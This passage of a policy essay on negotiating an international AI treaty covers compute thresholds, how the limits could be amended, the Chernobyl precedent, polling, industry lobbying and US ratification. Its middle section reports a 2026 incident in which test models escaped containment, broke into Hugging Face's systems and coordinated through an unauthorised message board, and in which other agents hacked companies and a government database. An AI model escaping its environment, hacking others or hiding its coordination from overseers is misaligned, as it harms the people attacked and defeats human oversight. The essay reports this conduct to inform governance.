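| 1.8-fold (slow end of the estimate) | 6 times as much | 7.8 years |
| 3-fold | 27 times | 4.2 years |
| 5.3-fold (fast end) | About 150 times | 2.8 years |
| 10-fold (hypothetical) | 1,000 times | 2 years |

The last column matters because both MIRI drafts let anyone run training below 10²² FLOP without approval, and a small unmonitored cluster can reach that limit. After a little over four years at the threefold rate, a small firm could legally do what the drafts prohibit today. Lowering the limit would then require inspecting thousands of small computer rooms.

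Arms control has had a similar problem. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers in 1972 but not the number of warheads on each missile. Both sides then added warheads, and a treaty capping them at 6,000 each came only in 1991.

If the research restrictions in both MIRI drafts worked, a compute limit would take longer to become outdated. But research is harder to monitor than chips, and Scher and colleagues concede in their July 2026 paper that new methods could make their version less effective.

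### Limits that can change without a new treaty

If every change to a number in an AI treaty required fresh ratification, the treaty would fall behind the technology almost immediately. Negotiators can avoid this by putting the numbers in an annex and agreeing on a simpler way to amend it.

Miotti proposes that the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold, and that an agency later gain the power to adjust it. The agency could also lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that it could safely build human-level AI and superintelligence.

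The procedure in the If Anyone Builds It draft is much faster. As in MIRI's later draft, the head of the agency can make an emergency change, which expires after thirty days unless a council approves it. This council has fifteen members and tries for 24 hours to reach consensus, then votes by simple majority. Ten members are enough for a quorum, so six could in principle tighten a limit that binds every party, including the United States and China. But amendments to the treaty's purposes or voting rules need every party's acceptance.

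Washington and Beijing would surely object to being outvoted by a council on which each had one seat. The later MIRI draft addresses this objection by giving both a veto, but either government could then restore an outdated limit by withholding its approval for a month. A treaty that combines fast updates with vetoes for the two leading powers therefore depends on their continued agreement.

Existing treaties offer compromises. Under the Montreal Protocol, a large enough majority can tighten agreed limits even for parties that voted against. The WHO's health regulations bind a state to an amendment unless it objects within a set period, as the United States did in July 2025. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows changes to its lists of chemicals if no party objects within 90 days. Its members first changed the lists after the 2018 attack in Salisbury, England, with Novichok, an unlisted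 nerve agent. The change took effect 27 months after the attack. At the threefold annual rate, a compute limit would weaken about twelvefold in that time.

Negotiators could also write the decline into the treaty, so that the limit falls by two thirds each year unless the parties vote to keep it. A state that wanted a looser limit would then have to win a vote and would no longer benefit from deadlock. The rate might be wrong, and an automatic cut could restrict harmless medical or scientific models. The council could exempt some of those models, as the If Anyone Builds It draft allows it to do by a two-thirds vote.

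### Setting a date for the second step

Supporters of a full halt are right that a modest treaty can use up time and political attention. After 1992, climate negotiators needed five years to agree on emissions limits and another seven to bring them into force. A notification treaty could delay stronger limits in the same way if governments treated it as proof that they had dealt with the problem.

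But the shortage of time also counts against a comprehensive treaty. If the danger is two years away, a negotiation covering chips, training, research and military enforcement would have to finish faster than any in the table. The nuclear powers did finish the 1963 test ban quickly, but they did so by leaving out underground tests.

An early institution can also be useful later. The If Anyone Builds It annotations note that the International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty could assign inspections to it a decade later. Their own draft treaty has to create a new agency. A notification treaty with a small technical secretariat would give a later halt an existing institution to build on, though the annotations do not recommend a staged approach.

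Sponsors could limit the risk of stopping early by putting both steps in one mandate. Governments would finish an agreement on incident reporting within a year, and the same body would then have to produce a protocol on training or recursive self-improvement by a fixed date. A government that objected to limits could still take part in the first step but would have to oppose the second openly. The Assembly could adopt such a mandate by vote. The reports filed in the first year would give negotiators evidence about which systems the protocol should cover.

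## What makes governments willing to negotiate?

A well-drafted mandate is no use unless enough governments want to vote for it. Many people who follow AI diplomacy think governments will want to only after a disaster. Their best evidence is a treaty on nuclear accidents that governments adopted in five months.

### How Chernobyl led to a treaty

A reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing in public until 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. On 5 May the leaders of the G7 called for a convention that would oblige states to report nuclear emergencies. On 14 May the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, proposed an international warning system too.

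Government experts met at the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna on 21 July and had drafted two conventions by 15 August, one on notification and one on help for the affected country. The agency's members adopted both on 26 September. The notification convention took effect a month later because it needed the consent of only three states.

The accident was only one reason for this speed. In January 1985, a few years after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the agency had issued voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents, so the experts had something to work from. Both Cold War blocs had asked for an international system within three weeks of the accident. The convention also required very little of governments. It contains no rules on how to build or run a reactor. A party has to warn others if radioactive material from an accident has crossed or may cross a border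 and could affect another state's safety. It does not have to report accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five recognised nuclear powers said they would do so voluntarily.

Governments adopted a convention on the safety of nuclear power stations in June 1994, eight years after Chernobyl. It relies on the parties reviewing each other's reports, without inspections or penalties. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Switzerland proposed adding stricter design requirements. In 2015 the parties adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

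The nuclear record suggests that a disaster makes governments quickly accept commitments that already demanded little of them. An AI disaster might therefore lead within months to a treaty on reporting incidents, but not to limits on frontier training. A disaster may not be enough to secure an agreement that demands more. Covid-19 killed millions of people, and states still cannot sign the Pandemic Agreement because they have not finished its annex. A disaster is not always necessary either, since governments concluded the Montreal Protocol largely because of scientific measurements.

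### The Hugging Face incident

A much smaller shock, involving AI, came in July 2026. Two models that OpenAI was testing escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for material that would help them complete the test, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026). One was GPT-5.6 Sol and the other was a more advanced model that OpenAI had not released. Hugging Face disclosed the attack in mid-July without identifying its source, and OpenAI confirmed its models' role on 21 July. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders* that the agents had carried out about 17,600 actions against Hugging Face's systems.

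The next table compares what governments did after the two events, counting from the Chernobyl explosion and from Hugging Face's disclosure.

| Time elapsed | Chernobyl | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | The G7 and the Soviet leader had called for an international system | The White House was monitoring the incident; members of Congress had proposed a shutdown law |
| 12 weeks | Experts were about to start drafting | The United States and China had agreed on a channel for AI incidents |
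| 20 weeks | Two draft conventions were ready for adoption | Governments had issued declarations but opened no treaty negotiations |

Within days, the White House said it was monitoring the incident, according to a 23 July report by Revell (2026), *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*. By 24 July, members of both parties had proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would make leading AI companies build a way to shut their models down and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it (Stan (2026), *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*). In August, after agents from Anthropic had also hacked other companies, members of both parties criticized the administration's limited response, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump under bipartisan fire after OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents go rogue*.

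The incident was widely discussed at the United Nations in September. The scientific panel described how the agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board, and warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", a word Aguirre quotes. On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) covers both events and reports that 128 of the 194 statements in that month's General Assembly debate mentioned AI. Four years earlier, five delegations had raised it. One hack cannot account for all of that growth, because AI had also changed so much in the meantime.

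US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system on 20 September that would let the United States and China flag incidents that threaten national security, as Sedensky (2026) explains in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. The timing and subject suggest that the Hugging Face incident may also have led to this channel, but the Associated Press report on the agreement, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), does not connect the two. The proposal was also narrow, since American officials kept chip export controls out of it (Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). If the incident did lead to the channel, it produced the same kind of agreement as Chernobyl did, but without a legal duty to report.

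The American position on binding rules hardly changed. In September Trump was still calling fears about AI a "hoax", and in October the White House wanted to rely on lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that experts doubted existing American law covers AI agents acting on their own.

### The case against waiting for another warning

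Andrea Miotti, who now runs ControlAI, considers the Hugging Face incident a sufficient warning. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) argues that governments should prohibit superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

A disaster is useful as a warning only if it frightens governments and leaves them able to act, and nobody can count on an AI disaster of that size. The Chernobyl accident was confined to one reactor, and reactors in other countries did not become more powerful while diplomats negotiated in Vienna, whereas AI models would keep advancing during negotiations. A frightened government might also put its military in charge of AI development or race harder to stay ahead of its rivals.

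Hugging Face was an obvious warning, yet neither leading power offered to limit its developers, so governments may move only after a disaster. That possibility is not a good reason to delay preparation. The experts of 1986 could draft quickly partly because somebody had written guidelines the year before. Similar groundwork on AI would help negotiators whether or not a disaster comes.

### What the public wants

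Politicians might also negotiate because voters want them to. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG ran the largest relevant survey. Pew Research Center has asked people in 25 countries whom they trust to regulate AI. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with American competitiveness, surveyed Americans. Two campaign groups, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute, commissioned or ran their own surveys. All these surveys predate the Hugging Face incident.

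| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne and KPMG | 48,340 people in 47 countries, November 2024 to January 2025 | Whether AI needs regulation, and what kind | 70% said it does; 76% expected international laws |
| Pew | About 30,000 adults in 25 countries, early 2025 | Whom they trust to regulate AI effectively | Median trust: EU 53%, United States 37%, China 27% |
| YouGov for ControlAI | 2,344 British adults, January 2025 | Whether to make developers prove safety before release; whether to ban AI smarter than humans | 87% for proof; 60% for a ban |
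| Gallup | 3,128 American adults, spring 2025 | Whether to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly | 80% yes |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 American adults, autumn 2025 | When companies should develop superhuman AI | 64% said only once it is proven safe and controllable, or never; 5% said as fast as possible |

Support for rules is broad, but the questions were easy to agree with, since few people will say that a company should release a product without showing that it is safe. None of the questions in the table were about whether respondents would accept slower models than a rival country's, or foreign inspectors in their country's data centres. The Pew result fits least well with the view that the United States and China should reach agreement first, because most people in the typical country surveyed trusted neither.

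So far these majorities have had little influence on governments. Britain still has no frontier AI law, and Trump has continued to reject international control. One likely reason is that people who favour regulation seldom choose a candidate because of it.

The nuclear freeze movement, which wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop making nuclear weapons, shows how much public pressure it can take to bring a government to negotiate. In June 1982 about a million people demonstrated in New York, and that November voters in eight American states approved freeze measures. President Reagan never accepted a freeze, but he opened talks on reducing long-range missiles in June 1982, partly in response to the movement. An AI treaty polls well, but its supporters have not held demonstrations close to the size of the one in New York.

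### Campaigns among legislators

Some campaigners go to legislators directly. ControlAI's staff meet them one at a time, explain why many researchers fear superintelligence, and ask them to support binding rules in public. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians from Westminster and the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had publicly backed such rules, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. This approach is inexpensive, and having colleagues who have already spoken out helps politicians who are reluctant to be the first to talk about human extinction.

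ControlAI has taken the same approach in Canada, whose government later signed the Norwegian-Finnish call and the Paris declaration. The briefings may have helped, but it is hard to say how much, because Canada already had a government AI safety institute and Yoshua Bengio, who lives there, had been warning its politicians for years.

Promises by legislators also tend to weaken once their party is in power. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons asks parliamentarians to pledge to work towards their country joining the nuclear ban treaty. Anthony Albanese signed the pledge, and in 2018 he persuaded Australia's Labor Party to make joining the treaty its policy. He became prime minister in May 2022, but three years later Australia still had not signed the treaty. Its alliance with the United States was an obvious reason. Legislators in Canada or Britain who wanted an AI treaty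 over American objections would put their governments in much the same position.

Legislators can more reliably create work for ministers by holding hearings, demanding a formal reply, or requiring the government to report on what it is doing to open talks.

### What the companies told the Security Council

France convened the Security Council meeting of 23 September and invited Bengio and the heads of three companies to speak. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that "we could lose control of the future to AI", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called badly managed AI a possible risk to all of humanity (ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026)). Clément Delangue of Hugging Face was more worried about a few companies or countries having powerful AI that others lacked.

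All of them wanted international cooperation, but they asked for different things. The table draws mainly on Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Bengio's request for licences comes from Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026).

| | Standards | Incidents | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Common ways to measure capabilities and risks | Fast reporting; secure channels for sharing threats | Companies should not build systems they cannot show to be safe |
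| Amodei | Common tests; ways for states to verify commitments | Notification when an incident affects global security | A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons |
| Delangue | Global standards for monitoring | Mandatory sharing of agents' full activity records | None; more open-source AI |
| Bengio | Agreements promoting AI that is safe by design | A common definition and a shared reporting system | Licences for frontier AI |

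A treaty on incident notification would satisfy all four. Amodei's request for verification goes further and would help anyone who later wanted to limit training. But the reports of the meeting do not mention any of the three executives asking for such a limit, and only Bengio wanted to require companies to get permission.

Altman and Amodei both said they would slow down if they saw a danger. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) pointed out that both companies had released new models in the week or so since they first called for a slower pace. They may have judged those models safe, but each company makes that judgment for itself while under competitive pressure. This is a good argument for a treaty that binds its competitors too. Altman came close to making that argument when he recalled that rival countries had cooperated before "in the face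 of a powerful new technology" (Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026)).

Delangue drew a different lesson from the attack on Hugging Face. His staff tried to use closed frontier models against the intruders, but the models' safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked them, so they used an open-source model from the Chinese developer Z.ai instead. Hugging Face would probably resist a treaty that restricted open models. China also supports open models, and its ambassador urged the Council to promote them.

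The governments' replies were less encouraging than the briefings. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed with the executives that governments could not leave the problem to them, and the French foreign minister wanted countries to write rules together at the UN. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said worries about control were no reason to pause development or "constrain it with new global governance structure". According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Russia's delegate wanted each state to decide its own controls and any dialogue to proceed by consensus.

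### What the industry lobbies against

In American politics, parts of the same industry have worked against much milder rules. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. In 2025 technology companies backed a proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to reject it. That August, investors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political fund of more than $100 million. It supports candidates who want a single, light set of national rules. Anthropic, by contrast, has given $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards.

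Companies that object to publishing safety tests in California would presumably object more strongly to foreign inspectors, although none of this lobbying was about a treaty, since nobody was negotiating one.

Altman also declined an invitation to testify to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, a week after speaking in New York, according to its chairman, Josh Hawley. The hearing was about attacks by AI agents. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reported that senators disagreed over whether slowing down would hand China the lead. Hawley, a Republican, wanted developers to pay for damage their systems cause. The day before the hearing, an advocacy group had sued OpenAI to stop its agents from accessing other people's computers without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

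### How the United States approves a treaty

Even a US president who wanted an AI treaty would need the Senate's approval. After the president negotiates the treaty and sends it to the Senate, the Foreign Relations Committee can hold hearings and decide whether to send it to a vote. The Constitution requires approval from two thirds of the senators present, so if all 100 vote, 34 can block it. If the Senate approves the treaty, the president then decides whether to ratify it.

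Just 34 senators can block a treaty in the US Senate, where approval requires a two-thirds vote. In December 2012, the Senate voted 61 to 38 for a UN convention on the rights of disabled people, modelled largely on existing American law, but the convention failed because it needed 66 votes. The Senate approved the Kigali amendment to the Montreal Protocol in 2022, but by only 69 votes to 27.

Presidents usually avoid this procedure. More than nine in ten American international agreements since the 1930s have been executive agreements, which are equally binding under international law. There are two main ways to make one that would matter for AI:

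- Congress can approve an agreement by ordinary law. This takes a simple majority in each house, although opponents in the Senate can usually force supporters to find 60 votes. Congress approved the 1972 limits on Soviet and American missile launchers this way.
- The president can conclude an agreement alone, relying on presidential powers or existing law. That would be enough for an incident channel, and perhaps for exchanges of test results.

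A US president acting alone probably could not agree to limit AI training. Since 1961 a federal law has required either a treaty or further legislation before the United States accepts significant limits on its armed forces or armaments, and that law could apply to a compute limit that covered military AI. Existing law also gives the government no clear power to stop a private company from training a large model. Even after the Senate had approved a treaty, creating that power would require legislation, and the House of Representatives would also have to pass it.

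### What the midterm elections change

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026 and will take control in January. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. A subpoena would be harder for an executive to refuse than the invitation Altman declined.

Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that strong US AI legislation had become much more likely. The industry's campaign groups did poorly in the elections and groups in favour of safety rules did well, although AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Any law would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

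The elections change the prospects for a treaty less. Supporters would still need many Republican votes in the Senate, and Congress cannot make a president negotiate a treaty or submit one for approval. But it can fund research on verification, require companies to report incidents, and give a federal agency power over large training runs. Those laws would be useful even without a treaty, and would let a later president join one more quickly.

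Trump's successor may well be the president who decides whether the United States signs a treaty. Trump's term ends in January 2029. If the General Assembly gave a mandate in December 2027 and the negotiations took 23 months, as they did for the Council of Europe's AI convention, the text would be ready in November 2029. A government deciding whether to open talks should therefore not treat Trump's refusal as final or count on his successor to agree.

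### What a partner would need to trust an American signature

China, or any other partner, would remember the Iran nuclear deal. President Obama concluded it in 2015 as a political commitment, without asking the Senate for approval. Before it was finished, 47 Republican senators told Iran's leaders in a letter that the next president could revoke it. Trump withdrew in May 2018, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying.

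Senate approval would help by showing that many members of both parties accepted the bargain, but it would not prevent a later withdrawal. Presidents left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019 without a vote in Congress. In 2023 Congress prohibited any president from leaving NATO without the consent of two thirds of the Senate or a new law. Congress could pass a similar restriction for an AI treaty, though no court has decided whether one is constitutional.

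A partner would also want the limits written into American law, with an agency to enforce them and penalties for companies that break them. Then a president who lost interest could not stop complying just by cancelling an executive order. The notice period for leaving would have to be longer than the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty's six months, since the American lead in AI may be no longer than that. A notice period of a year or more, with inspectors still in the data centres, would give the other side a better chance to respond.

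American negotiators could make Senate approval more likely by involving senators early. In 1985 the Senate set up a bipartisan group whose members travelled to Geneva to follow the arms talks with the Soviet Union and meet the delegations. Three years later the Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5. The new Congress could set up a similar group for AI in January. Its members could start with the US–China dialogue, since there is no treaty negotiation to attend.
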